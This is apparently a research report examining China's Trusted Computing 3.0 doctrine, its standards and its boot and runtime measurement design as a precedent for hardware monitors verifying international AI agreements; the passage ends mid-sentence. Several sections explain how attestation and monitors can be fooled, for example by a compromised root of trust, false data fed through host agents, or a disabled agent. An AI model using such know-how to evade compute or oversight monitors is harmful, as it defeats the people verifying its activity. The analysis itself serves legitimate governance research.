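# China's Trusted Computing 3.0 as a precedent for independent monitors in AI verification

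## What is a root of trust, and why might an AI agreement need one?

Trusted Computing 3.0 is a Chinese computer security doctrine. It divides a machine into an ordinary computer, which does the work, and a separate trusted module, which starts first, checks the computer's firmware and software, and can halt it. The doctrine is one branch of trusted computing, a field that tries to establish what software a machine is running. AI governance researchers face much the same problem. If rival states agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know what the other's data centres were computing, and neither could rely on the other's account.

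Software alone cannot prove what a machine is running. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* that malware with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch that program off and stay hidden. Attackers had also begun to target firmware (the code on the circuit board that runs at power-on) and the bootloader (the small program that loads the operating system), which antivirus programs rarely checked. Engineers therefore wanted a record of the machine's software that the software could not rewrite.

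### Measuring a machine as it starts

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash function. It takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character in the file produces an entirely different string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to a file that produces it, or find two files that produce the same string. Finding two such files can become easier over time. SHA-1, an older function, was designed so that this would take 2<sup>80</sup> attempts. A 2005 attack reduced the number to 2<sup>69</sup>, and Osborn and Challener report that estimates were near 2<sup>61.5</sup> by 2013.

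In trusted computing, a measurement is the hash of a piece of code or data, and a baseline value is the hash it should have. If the two match, the code is bit-for-bit identical to the code somebody approved, though approved code can still contain a security hole. Somebody also has to supply the baselines and replace them after every update. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as the likely suppliers.

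A chain of trust applies measurement to the whole start-up process. The first code to run measures the next component before handing over control to it. That component does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Each component is measured before it runs so that it cannot interfere with its own measurement.

The measurements then need a safe place. On most PCs this is the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip whose specification comes from an industry consortium called the Trusted Computing Group. According to Osborn and Challener, the consortium wanted a part that added no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so it made the TPM a passive chip that only responds to commands from the machine's software. The chip contains special registers, and software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only "extend" a register, by this rule:

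new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Weinhold's university lecture slides, *Trusted Computing*, give the same rule as PCR := SHA256(PCR | X), where PCR stands for "platform configuration register". This lets a single 32-byte register represent any number of measurements in their exact order. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can take a measurement out again, because the hash runs only one way.

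A machine might start its firmware, then its bootloader, then its operating system, with approved measurements f, b and s respectively. A small block of start-up code measures the firmware, the firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system. If an intruder has altered the bootloader, its measurement is b* instead of b.

| Step | Approved machine | Machine with an altered bootloader |
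|---|---|---|
| Power-on | R0 = all zeros | R0 = all zeros |
| Firmware | R1 = H(R0 ‖ f) | R1 = H(R0 ‖ f) |
| Bootloader | R2 = H(R1 ‖ b) | R2* = H(R1 ‖ b*) |
| Operating system | R3 = H(R2 ‖ s) | R3* = H(R2* ‖ s) |

The final values differ even though the operating system is the same on both machines, because the change to the bootloader carries through every later step. Once running, the altered bootloader can send the TPM any measurement, including s while it loads a doctored operating system. But the firmware recorded b* before the bootloader ran. To hide the change, the bootloader would need an input x for which H(R2* ‖ x) equals R3, and a sound hash function makes finding one infeasible.

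If the intruder instead alters the small block of start-up code, that code could send f, b and s to the TPM while running something else, and the register would still end at the expected R3. No later check would catch the change. A component in this position is called a root of trust. Everyone has to assume that it behaves correctly because, in the words of the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), its "misbehavior is not detectable". Osborn and Challener therefore want the first code to be completely write-protected.

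The Trusted Computing Group distinguishes three roots of trust, for measuring, storing and reporting. The TPM does the storing and reporting, while start-up code on the main processor of the machine being examined usually does the measuring. The Chinese doctrine instead assigns measuring to a separate module, the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM).

Servers already contain a small computer that runs before the main processor does, called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It sits on the server's board, has its own processor and memory, and draws standby power whenever the server is plugged in. Administrators use it to switch the machine on and off, read its temperatures and replace its firmware remotely. Because the BMC starts early and controls the server's power, it is an obvious place for a check that has to run first. The same features make it dangerous if an attacker controls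 it, and its own firmware needs measuring too.

*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes measured boot, in which the machine records each measurement and continues starting up even if one is bad. The same machine can also use secure boot, which checks the manufacturer's digital signature on each component and halts the start-up if any check fails. In the example above, measured boot would have started the compromised machine and left evidence of the compromise, while secure boot would have stopped at the bootloader.

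Some systems continue to block unapproved code after start-up. *Trusted Computing*, documentation for the Linux-based operating system openEuler, describes an allowlist that prevents modified or unrecognised programs from running. The Trusted Computing Group's stated philosophy is more permissive. A platform "may enter any state possible", including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately, and someone else then decides what to do.

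### Convincing someone at a distance

Remote attestation carries that report to a party who cannot touch the machine. It runs as follows.

1. The distant party sends a nonce, a random number for this one occasion.
2. Software on the machine passes the nonce to the TPM and requests a "quote".
3. The TPM hashes its register values together with the nonce and signs the result with a key under its protection.
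4. The distant party checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the register values with the baselines.

Without the nonce, a compromised machine could send a quote from before it was compromised. The machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements, since a register value alone shows only that something differs. The distant party applies the extend rule to the log entries in order. If the result equals the signed value, the log matches what the TPM recorded. In the three-step example, the second entry would then reveal the altered bootloader.

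The *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, separates the party that appraises such evidence from the party that relies on the result. This separation could be useful in an international agreement because an inspectorate might appraise evidence on behalf of several governments.

A signature is only as trustworthy as the key that made it. The TPM's attestation key signs only digests that the chip itself has computed, so the host can't forge a quote. But a stranger can't tell from a signature alone whether the TPM is genuine, so the scheme depends on certificates. The manufacturer typically certifies that the chip is genuine, and a further certificate confirms that it is properly attached to the machine it reports on. A firm that checks its employees' laptops can accept this reliance on the chip maker because it has no particular reason to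 think the chip maker is working against it. A state does have such a reason when the chip maker is in a rival's territory.

### The problem of an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security for the parties to an agreement. The prover is the government or company whose AI computing is being examined. The verifier is the party that needs convincing, perhaps another government or an international body. The paper covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for months. One hypothetical rule in the paper would require developers to test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to address that risk before deploying the model widely.

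Under this scheme, the prover first declares its large computing clusters and what it ran on them, including the models, data and code. The verifier must then establish that the declared work took place as described and complied with the rules, and that no undeclared work took place on those clusters or on hidden ones. A monitor attached to the chips can help show that a declaration is accurate and that nothing else ran on the same machines, but it cannot help with a data centre that the verifier does not know about.

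The prover will not hand all this over openly, because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and a rival that copied them would have the model. Instead, a monitor can send the verifier only hashes of the data that enters and leaves a data centre. The verifier learns nothing useful from the hashes, but the prover can't later claim that the data was different. The verifier then picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility that lets out little more than a verdict.

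In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the prover has misreported a fraction p of its records, k random challenges will expose at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data centre handles.

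The calculation assumes that the device computed the right hashes. This is the root-of-trust problem again, but now two parties with opposing concerns must both trust the device. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the prover must not be able to smuggle significant amounts of information past the device, since it could then carry off the results of undeclared work, and the verifier must not be able to extract the prover's secrets through it. Baker and colleagues add that such a device could conceal functions for sabotage as well as espionage.

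The most direct approach would be for AI chips to attest to their own work. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, secure boot would ensure that each chip runs only approved system software, which would sign a certificate for everything the chip computes. This would give the fullest view of the computation, but they doubt that present chips are secure enough. They cite a graduate student who broke Intel's TPM in 2020, despite its high security certification. The party that approves a chip's system software is usually the vendor, which may be the other side's national champion. Most flaws in finished silicon also cannot be repaired. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion; by one estimate, Nvidia shipped roughly that many data-centre processors in 2023. Baker and colleagues therefore consider separate monitoring devices, which engineers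 could build for security alone and fit to existing machines.

A separate monitor is not automatically trustworthy, because it is also hardware that somebody made. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking that a chip is what its designers say it is would be sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might plant a malicious block in the design, tamper with the chemistry of the transistors or swap the die inside the package. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a design in which no processor needs to be trusted by both parties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that it would be hard for both parties to gain confidence in existing chips, and suggests using a data centre that both trust.

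None of this is ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists remote attestation good enough for a treaty among the mechanisms that still need research and development. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if states do not trust the monitoring of chips, they may have to reveal all their AI workloads or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it.

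Most of these objections are technical, but a state could also reject a technically sound monitor because it does not want foreign hardware to have authority over its computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification mechanisms, explicitly excludes such sovereignty concerns from its analysis. The Chinese doctrine is relevant to them because China already endorses a module that is separate from the host computer, starts before it and can stop it. That module protects a computer's owner against intruders, whereas a monitor under an agreement would have to protect another state against the owner. This difference leaves open whether the module could be a model for such a monitor.

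## Where did Trusted Computing 3.0 come from, and how firmly does the Chinese state back it?

Trusted Computing 3.0 is largely the work of Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and his team at Beijing University of Technology. In *The Strategy of TC 3.0*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argued for it by criticising how China protected its networks. They wrote that many security products ran on top of the operating system they were supposed to protect, so an attacker could easily bypass them, and that technical standards had fallen behind new technologies such as cloud computing.

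### Three generations of trusted computing

Shen and colleagues divide the history of the field into three stages. In Trusted Computing 1.0, engineers sought reliability by diagnosing faults and keeping backups. Trusted Computing 2.0 arrived with the TPM, which gave a single machine a hardware root of trust. Shen and colleagues object that it left the computer's architecture unchanged and so could not actively defend the machine.

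Version 3.0, the Chinese stage of trusted computing, runs protection in parallel with computing, and the machine can be measured and controlled throughout without human intervention. Shen and colleagues call this "active immunity" because, like an immune system, it tells "self" from "non-self". In practice, "self" means whatever somebody has approved, including any flaws it has, so their claim that this prevents attackers from using vulnerabilities is too strong.

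Shen came up with the numbering, which makes the Chinese design look like the TPM's successor, although the TPM is still in use, including in China.

The paper sums up China's contribution in six phrases, which correspond roughly to the following:

1. Independent cryptography, in the form of the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which uses Chinese algorithms and a double-certificate structure.
2. A controllable chip, the TPCM.
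3. A motherboard with two functions, which carries a measuring node so that the chain of trust begins at power-on.
4. Trusted software, which runs beside the host's own software.
5. A peer-to-peer scheme with three parties for connecting machines to a network.
6. "Ecological application", which seems to mean adoption across the whole industry.

The chip and the motherboard matter most for an AI monitor because they put the check outside the host. In the paper, Shen and colleagues also propose that a trusted third party, accepted by both the cloud provider and its customers, monitor cloud computing services. They suggest that a government supervision department or a certification centre could do this. The doctrine therefore already allows for an outsider to monitor a computer's operator, although Shen and colleagues have a domestic outsider in mind.

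Independence from foreign technology was a strong motive. A dispute in 2013 and 2014 over Windows 8 and TPM 2.0 had strengthened it, because Chinese critics feared these products would give foreign companies control of Chinese computers. *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2016) argued that China should not treat negotiations with foreign IT companies as purely commercial, and that it should inspect their products under its own rules and obtain enough information for "real control".

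### From doctrine to industry

In 2014 supporters founded the Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance to bring the design to market. By 2016 it had 13 professional committees and more than 180 members, drawn from companies, universities, research institutes and users. Shen and colleagues also counted more than 40 organisations working on standards and more than 40 patents, and concluded that the technology was ready for industrial production.

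Zhang and colleagues were less confident, even though the two papers share several authors and appeared in the same journal issue. They wrote that a lack of standards had "seriously restricted" the technology's development. They also asked the state to pay in full for replacing foreign systems in the party, the government, the army and other core systems, and to set aside extra money for adapting trusted products. These requests are evidence that the doctrine's supporters still lacked such funding in 2016.

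The 2016 strategy paper and the university both report early uses in television and electricity. Shen and colleagues name the national grid's power dispatch system and say its protection met the fourth of the five levels in China's national security scheme. The English version of their paper describes the television use as "closed-circuit TV (CCTV) systems". This may be a mistranslation of China Central Television, which has the same initials, since the university refers to "radio and television".

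The state has given the work some direct support. According to Beijing University of Technology, Shen's team set up a demonstration base for Trusted Computing 3.0 under the leadership of the Ministry of Public Security, and its research won a second prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Awards. This support doesn't require anyone to install a TPCM.

### Are the standards compulsory?

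Chinese standards show their legal force in their numbers. A national standard that begins with "GB" is mandatory, while "GB/T" marks a recommended one, which an organisation can ignore unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. The main standards for the Chinese design are these:

- GB/T 36639-2018, on trusted platforms for servers
- *GB/T 37935-2019*, on the Trusted Software Base (TSB), the software of the protection part
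- GB/T 38638-2020, on the overall architecture
- *GM/T 0012-2020*, on the interface of the TCM, in force since July 2021
- *GB/T 40650-2021*, on the TPCM
- GB/T 29829-2022, on the cryptographic platform that supports trusted computing

All five national standards are recommended, not mandatory, and so is the TCM standard, an industry standard from the cryptography regulator. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), a catalogue from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists all five. TC260 is the committee responsible for national cybersecurity standards. The catalogue also lists a mandatory standard from 2025 on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025. China can evidently make a technical standard compulsory, but it has not done so for the TPCM.

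Work on the standards also continues. TC260 announced in July 2025 that it would revise the server standard, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard* (2025) still describes as recommended. The committee consulted on a draft from 11 February to 12 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on draft revised national standard* (2026).

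The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance writes its own "group standards", which rank below national ones. The *Technical Specification for BMC-Based TPCM*, by Zhang Jianbiao, Liu Yanhui and colleagues, builds the module around a server's management controller. Huawei, the server maker Inspur and the processor designer Phytium helped draft it. The alliance was still active in March 2026, when it completed a draft of its *Reference Architecture for Trusted Depth Defense to Information Systems*.

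### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme

A recommended standard can still be binding in practice if a compulsory scheme relies on it. The obvious candidate is the Ministry of Public Security's Multi-Level Protection Scheme. DigiChina's *Translation: Chinese Government Clarifies Cybersecurity Authorities* (2020) explains that the scheme ranks networks by their sensitivity and by the harm that an attack on them could do to national security. Networks with higher ranks face tougher requirements.

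The Cybersecurity Law made following the scheme a legal duty in 2017, and Article 23 of the amended law, in force since 1 January 2026, keeps that duty. The article, as given in Eduverse's *Cybersecurity Law (2025 Amendment)* (2025), requires network operators to take measures against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, back up important data and use encryption, but it does not mention trusted computing.

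*GB/T 22239-2019*, the scheme's baseline standard, contains the technical detail. It too is formally only recommended, but operators under the scheme cannot simply ignore it. Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)* describes how the ministry enforces it through compulsory filing and periodic assessment by licensed testing organisations. A companion document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Evaluation Requirement for Classified Protection of Cybersecurity* (2019), covers the assessment.

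The baseline standard has a clause on "trusted verification" at each of the four levels it covers. The scope of verification grows with the level, as the clauses for communication equipment show.

| Level | Attackers the level is meant to withstand | What operators may verify from a root of trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals with few resources | Start-up and system programs, with an alarm if a check fails |
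| 2 | Small outside groups with modest resources | Also important settings and communication applications, with a record sent to the security management centre |
| 3 | Organised groups with richer resources | Also applications at key points while they run |
| 4 | Hostile organisations at the level of a state | Also applications at every point while they run, with the results correlated |

Trusted verification is optional at levels 1 to 4, including the level meant to withstand a hostile state. In the English translation, the clauses at levels 1 and 2 both open "It may, based on the trusted root, carry out". The clauses at levels 3 and 4 use the same Chinese verb, *kě* (may), where a binding clause would use *yīng* (shall). Neighbouring clauses are binding even at level 1, where an operator "shall" check the integrity of data in transit and the computer room "shall be equipped with fire extinguishing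 device".

The clauses also do not name the TPCM, only a root of trust, which could be a TPM or a TCM. If a check fails, they call for an alarm and, from level 2, a record for the management centre, but not for the machine to stop. This is closer to measured boot than to a module that can halt its host. The scheme therefore endorses checking software from a root of trust, but not the separateness or the power to intervene that would make the Chinese design a precedent for an AI monitor.

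Some operators seem to treat the clauses as stricter than they are. A condensed, undated version of Alibaba Cloud's *How Trusted Computing Strengthens Cloud Security* says the standard "mandates" verification. The company meets it with TCM chips and its own software. A large cloud company may well prefer to satisfy an optional clause before an assessment than to argue about its wording, so the scheme probably does encourage some form of trusted computing.

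SESEC still listed the 2019 edition of the baseline standard in April 2026. The legislation behind the scheme has also moved slowly. KPMG's *Interpreting and Responding to MLPS 2.0* (2019) reported that the ministry had drafted new regulations for it. Ma's *Generative AI Is Evolving Faster* (2026) reported that the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng was still calling for their enactment at a conference on the scheme in January 2026. The conference organisers also presented the first certificate for a level 5 system. The baseline standard omits level 5 because such systems come under special arrangements, which could be stricter.

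### Critical infrastructure

Regulations from 2021 also require operators of power grids, banks, telecommunications and other critical systems to give priority to buying "secure and trustworthy" network products and services. Supporters of Trusted Computing 3.0 can cite this requirement in their favor, because Chinese uses the same word, *kěxìn*, for "trustworthy" and for the "trusted" in trusted computing. But the regulations do not define the phrase as trusted computing or mention the TPCM, so a product could presumably qualify because its supplier is reliable or because it has passed a security review.

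The main technical standard for these operators, GB/T 39204-2022, is also only a recommended one. It supplements the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, and *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Capability Requirements and Evaluation* (2025), a draft group standard, likewise builds on the work operators have already done under the scheme. The same optional clauses on trusted verification therefore apply to critical infrastructure.

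The amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan, according to Fang's *Entering a New Stage of the "Intelligent Age"*. Testing may also become more uniform, since TC260 published a draft standard in June 2026 for evaluating the security of critical infrastructure, with comments due by 16 August (USITO, 2026). Both changes give operators more reason to take their duties seriously, but neither makes trusted verification mandatory.

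### How widely is it used?

There is little evidence on deployment, and nearly all of it comes from people with a stake in the technology. Neither Shen's team nor the university says how many machines in television or the power grid contain a TPCM, or whether those modules can stop their hosts. The alliance's membership is weak evidence of deployment, because a company can join without selling anything.

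Alibaba Cloud, a large potential user, describes the TPM and the TCM as mature commercial products, but the TPCM as "not yet widely commercialized". Its article discusses the 2019 edition of the scheme, so it dates from 2019 or later and could be several years out of date. Some suppliers have since moved towards the design. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* uses Shen's label and calls for a move from passive measurement to active control. Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who work for a storage company, built a TPCM into a solid-state drive (*Research and Implementation of Key Technologies of TPCM Based on Secure SSD*, 2026).

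Chinese buyers can still fit the older, passive kind of chip that Trusted Computing 3.0 is supposed to supersede. For one server, Lenovo's *Enable TPM* offers customers in mainland China a choice between a TCM and a TPM on a small add-on card. For another, Lenovo's *Enable TPM* offers them only a TPM 2.0 card. Lenovo does not support a built-in TPM for these customers on either server, so conditions in China do affect the hardware.

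### Rival Chinese approaches

The Chinese state also supports other security doctrines. Wu Jiangxing, also a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has developed a theory called "endogenous security", in which safety comes from the way a system is built and not from later patches. His best-known technique runs the same task on several systems with different designs and compares their outputs. If an attacker exploits a flaw in one system, its output will usually differ from the others, and a controller can then replace that system.

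Wu's technique looks for disagreement between systems, so unlike a TPCM it doesn't need a baseline value for every piece of approved code. It can therefore catch an attack that misuses approved code, which a hash comparison would miss. However, the operator has to run several systems to do one job, and the technique fails if most of them share the same flaw.

Wu spoke at the January 2026 conference on the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, the scheme that Shen's followers cite in support of their own design. Ma reports that Wu applied his theory to AI and argued that nobody can completely rule out design weaknesses in computers that run stored programs. A TPCM is such a computer, so the argument would apply to it too. Wu also proposed credible safety tests for AI, modeled on quality supervision in the car industry, to give government supervision an agreed basis.

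TC260 has taken up a version of the idea. Its secretariat published a research report on endogenous and boundary security for 6G mobile networks (Qiu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Research Report*), with technical support from China Mobile, the equipment maker ZTE and the national internet emergency centre. "Endogenous security" is a looser term there than in Wu's theory, and a research report has less weight than a standard. But it shows that the committee behind the TPCM standard is exploring other foundations for security.

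That committee has also issued recommended standards on several Western-style approaches. SESEC's catalogue includes two on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside a processor, and one on confidential computing, which shields data during processing. It also lists one on "zero trust" networks, which check every request, even those from inside the network. These standards have the same legal status as the TPCM standard, so a Chinese negotiator who preferred another kind of monitor could cite Chinese standards for that too.

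## How does the trusted module start first, measure the host and control it?

The Chinese design has a computing part (the ordinary host) and a protection part that checks it. Under the alliance's specification for BMC-based modules, in force since July 2025, the protection part can access everything in the computing part, including its memory, but the computing part cannot directly access anything in the protection part. The two communicate only through a secure channel. In principle, an intruder who takes over the host therefore does not also gain control of the protection part.

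### The parts and their jobs

Three components inside the machine and one outside it share the work.

- The TPCM starts each check, collects the data, stores the policies and acts on the result.
- The TCM does the cryptography, such as hashing and signing, and has its own protected storage.
- The TSB checks the host's operating system and applications against the policies.
- The trusted management centre is a central platform that writes the policies and baseline values, sends them out to the machines and assesses the state of each one.

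The alliance's specification counts the TPCM, TCM and TSB together as the root of trust, which makes the root of trust large. openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* describes the TPCM as a small computer with its own processor, memory, firmware and software, including an operating system. Every extra piece of code can contain a flaw, and an inspector would find it much easier to examine the short block of start-up code that does the measuring in a typical PC with a TPM.

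The specification also requires cryptographic algorithms that meet the rules of China's cryptography regulator. The national architecture standard, GB/T 38638-2020 from the Standardization Administration of China, is less strict and allows either a TCM or a TPM in the cryptographic role. A machine could therefore follow the Chinese architecture and still use a chip built to the Trusted Computing Group's specification.

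openEuler lists five interactions between the TPCM and the other components:

1. The TPCM gives the TSB an environment to run in and supports its measurements and decisions.
2. It calls on the TCM for cryptography when it measures something, verifies it or stores it confidentially.
3. It connects to the trusted management centre, which manages its policies and handles its reports.
4. It reaches the host's hardware over a bus (the shared wiring between components) in order to monitor it.
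5. An agent, a small program inside the host's operating system, collects code and data about whatever the policy protects and gives them to the TPCM. The TPCM forwards them to the TSB, which analyses them against its policy library.

The module can get information about the host by reading the hardware directly or by receiving data from an agent. The difference matters a great deal if the host's owner is under suspicion, because the owner controls the software around the agent.

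### From power-on to a running system

The trusted module starts first because a check is of little use if an attacker can act before it. *A Novel Design of Trusted Platform Control Module*, an early TPCM proposal, pointed out that the Trusted Computing Group's design put the first measuring code in the BIOS, the host's boot firmware, where an attacker might tamper with it. It proposed moving this code into the module and starting the module before the main processor.

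Chinese standards now require the trusted module to start first. GB/T 38638-2020 makes the TPCM the "first running component" of the machine, and the alliance's specification cites the same rule from the national TPCM standard. With a BMC-based module, the machine starts up as follows.

1. The TPCM starts on a processor core of its own inside the BMC chip, from firmware that has its own safeguards.
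2. The protection part checks the rest of itself, which means the BMC's bootloader and operating system and then the TSB.
3. It measures the host's BIOS before the host starts running.
4. The host starts, and an agent in the BIOS helps the module to check the bootloader.
5. An agent in the bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system.
6. An agent in the operating system helps to check the applications.

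Many Linux machines have two bootloaders, a short one called shim and a longer one called GRUB. On these machines, shim helps the module check GRUB. If only one part of the server resets, the checks for that part run again.

The self-check in step 2 guards against an attack on the BMC itself. Huawei says the version in its own product removes a window of hundreds of milliseconds between the BMC's start and the processor's, during which an attacker could plant malicious code.

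From step 4 onwards, the module might not read the software directly. In the specification's example of the messages between the two parts, the host sends a component's type, version and hash, and the module confirms receipt. The host then asks for the result and receives a 0 for success or a 1 for failure. So in this example the host calculates the hash, and the module only compares it with the baseline.

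In the earlier example of a three-stage start-up, a TPM would miss an intruder's change to the first block of start-up code. A TPCM would detect the change because it measures that code before the processor can run it, and the hash would not match.

If the start-up code and firmware are sound and the intruder has altered only the bootloader, the firmware has already passed its check, so it will send the bootloader's actual hash, b*, and the module will reply with a 1. At this stage the design works much like an ordinary chain of trust, with the main difference that the module replies before the bootloader runs. But the firmware still has to act on that reply, and an intruder who exploited a flaw in the approved firmware could send the expected hash b and load the altered bootloader anyway. To catch this, the module would have to read the host's memory directly.

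GB/T 38638-2020 doesn't say what should happen after a failed measurement. It calls for the TPCM to "actively arbitrate and control" based on its measurements, which leaves the response to policy. An operator might well prefer an alarm to a blocked startup, because a strict policy would stop a healthy machine from starting if its firmware had been updated but the management centre had not yet issued the new baseline.

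### Holding back the processor

The board needs suitable circuits to keep the main processor waiting. Ma, Chai and colleagues (2026) write in *TPCM authentication trusted starting method and device based on X86 platform*, a patent application from the industrial automation company Hollysys, that some boards with Chinese processors already have them. On these boards, the module can read the firmware while holding the processor in reset. Boards for x86 processors, the kind Intel makes, generally support only the TPM standard and lack these circuits.

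Ma and colleagues propose adding two controls to an x86 board. One is a switch on the connection to the flash memory chip that stores the firmware, so that either the TPCM or the processor can read the chip, but not both. The other is control over the power supply to the processor's cores. When someone first turns the machine on, the following happens:

1. The switch connects the flash chip to the TPCM and disconnects it from the processor, which has no core power.
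2. A circuit sends the TPCM a reset signal. The TPCM starts up, reads the firmware from a preset range of addresses and checks its integrity.
3. If the firmware passes, the TPCM signals the power circuit to turn the processor on.
4. The switch connects the flash chip to the processor, which loads the firmware and starts the machine.

This control is strong because malicious firmware cannot interfere with a processor that has no power. The processor also has no connection to the flash chip, so it cannot alter the firmware during the check.

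A restart offers weaker protection. The processor keeps its power and its connection to the flash chip, runs the first part of the firmware and then pauses at a preset point. The switch reconnects the flash chip to the TPCM for another check only once the processor has paused. If the firmware passes, the processor regains its connection and continues from where it paused.

The processor has therefore already run some of the firmware before the module checks it. If an intruder had rewritten that portion while the machine was running, the new code might skip the pause or do its damage before the pause. An operator who wanted the stronger check every time could cut the power completely instead of restarting. The document is a patent application, so it does not show that anyone has built the circuit or tested it against an attacker.

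In *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to terminals, the devices at the edge of a network. They argue that the von Neumann architecture, the basic plan of nearly all modern computers, has no independent protective component because its designers did not have to consider today's attacks. In their design, the TPCM and a few basic components get power first. The TPCM then measures the environment in which the processor will run and controls the processor's power and the initial settings of the other devices. Trust extends from the TPCM to the rest of the machine as it starts.

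Controlling the settings of other devices covers more than a BIOS check. A network card or storage drive often has its own processor and firmware, which an attacker could use to bypass a check of the main processor alone. Huang and colleagues also want the architecture to establish where a device came from and help manage it after installation.

The module's designers wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment. Shen co-wrote it. Huang Jianhui is the first listed drafter of the national TPCM standard, and his affiliations include Shanghai Suanshi Technology, a company that helped draft the standard.

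### Where does the trusted software base run?

Descriptions of the TSB differ on whether it belongs to the host or to the module. In their 2016 plan for cloud computing, Shen and colleagues put "basic trusted software" in hosts and virtual machines and suggested that users install it on their own terminals, which suggests that it runs inside the protected machine. In GB/T 38638-2020, the TSB monitors applications that run on the host's basic software, but the standard does not make clear where the TSB itself runs. GB/T 37935-2019, the TSB standard, defines the TSB only as a collection of software elements that support the platform's trustworthiness.

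The alliance's specification explicitly places the TSB on the TPCM, in the protection part, and only the TSB's agents in the host. openEuler also describes the TPCM as the environment in which the TSB operates, although its list of the module's contents has "TCB", probably a slip for "TSB". The alliance's document is a group standard for one type of module, so a different product could still put more of the software in the host.

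The TSB's location matters because it makes the decisions. GB/T 37935-2019 divides the TSB into control, measurement and decision mechanisms and a library of baseline values. If these ran under the host's operating system, an attacker who took over that system could alter the baselines or change every failed result to a pass. With the TSB in the protection part, the attacker would have to feed it false data through the agents or break into the module.

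### Checks while the machine runs

A start-up check cannot detect an attack that begins later, and a server may run for months without restarting. The Chinese design therefore adds "dynamic measurement", which the alliance's specification defines as assessing a system's integrity and the safety of its behaviour while it runs. These checks cover the kernel, important files and applications.

Checks on applications start when the agent intercepts an action inside the operating system, such as an attempt to start a program, and passes the relevant data to the protection part. The TSB compares the data with its policy and baselines, and the agent helps carry out the decision. The kernel must also supply data through an agent so that the TSB can check it during operation. The specification sets no interval for these checks, so an operator could presumably make them frequent or rare.

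The module can also read the host's memory, firmware and input/output over a bus connection, without relying on the host to supply them. This is harder to fool, but the memory arrives as a long series of raw bytes. An agent inside the operating system can look up the list of running programs, whereas to find that list in raw memory, the module would have to know how that version of the operating system arranges its memory, which can change with an update.

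The disadvantage is that the agent runs on the machine under examination. The TSB measures the agent's code to check that nobody has altered it, but an unaltered agent can still give false answers if a compromised kernel supplies it with false data. The module might detect the false data by reading the memory over the bus, if it can locate the relevant data there. However, the specification has the agents collect the important measurement data for the host's later start-up stages and its running software.

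This reliance on agents is reasonable for a company protecting its own servers, because the company wants the agents to work. A government trying to hide an AI training run would have an incentive to stop them from working, and it would control the operating system. The specification's list of host software to measure runs from the BIOS through the kernel to the applications, but it doesn't mention AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training. A monitor for an AI agreement would need to check those too.

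According to Huawei, its module should respond to events such as an unauthorised component loading, a program breaking a security policy, or software failing to match the list of trusted software. The module can then stop the process, block the suspicious component, disable a compromised processor core or force the server to reboot.

Some of these responses depend on the host more than others. A BMC controls the server's power, so it can force a reboot even if the operating system is hostile. A process exists only within the operating system, so the module probably has to stop it through the agent. An attacker who disabled the agent might therefore escape the milder responses, and the module would then have to reboot or shut down the whole machine.

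### Two machines and a third party

The design also covers connections between machines. GB/T 38638-2020 requires a "trusted connection" to authenticate the user and the machine and to assess the machine's integrity before it joins a network. The national standard GB/T 29828-2013 sets out the method, and GB/T 38644-2020 covers how to test it.

The US patent *Trusted Network Connect System Based on Tri-Element Peer Authentication* (Xiao, Cao and colleagues, 2012), held by the Chinese company Iwncomm, explains the idea by criticising the Trusted Computing Group's equivalent. When a laptop joins an office network under that scheme, a server checks the laptop's software without having its own checked by the laptop. The laptop may not even be able to validate the server's certificate, because doing so requires a network connection it does not yet have.

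Xiao and colleagues instead use three parties. An access requestor wants to join the network, an access controller guards the entrance, and a policy manager vouches for each of them to the other. The scheme works like this:

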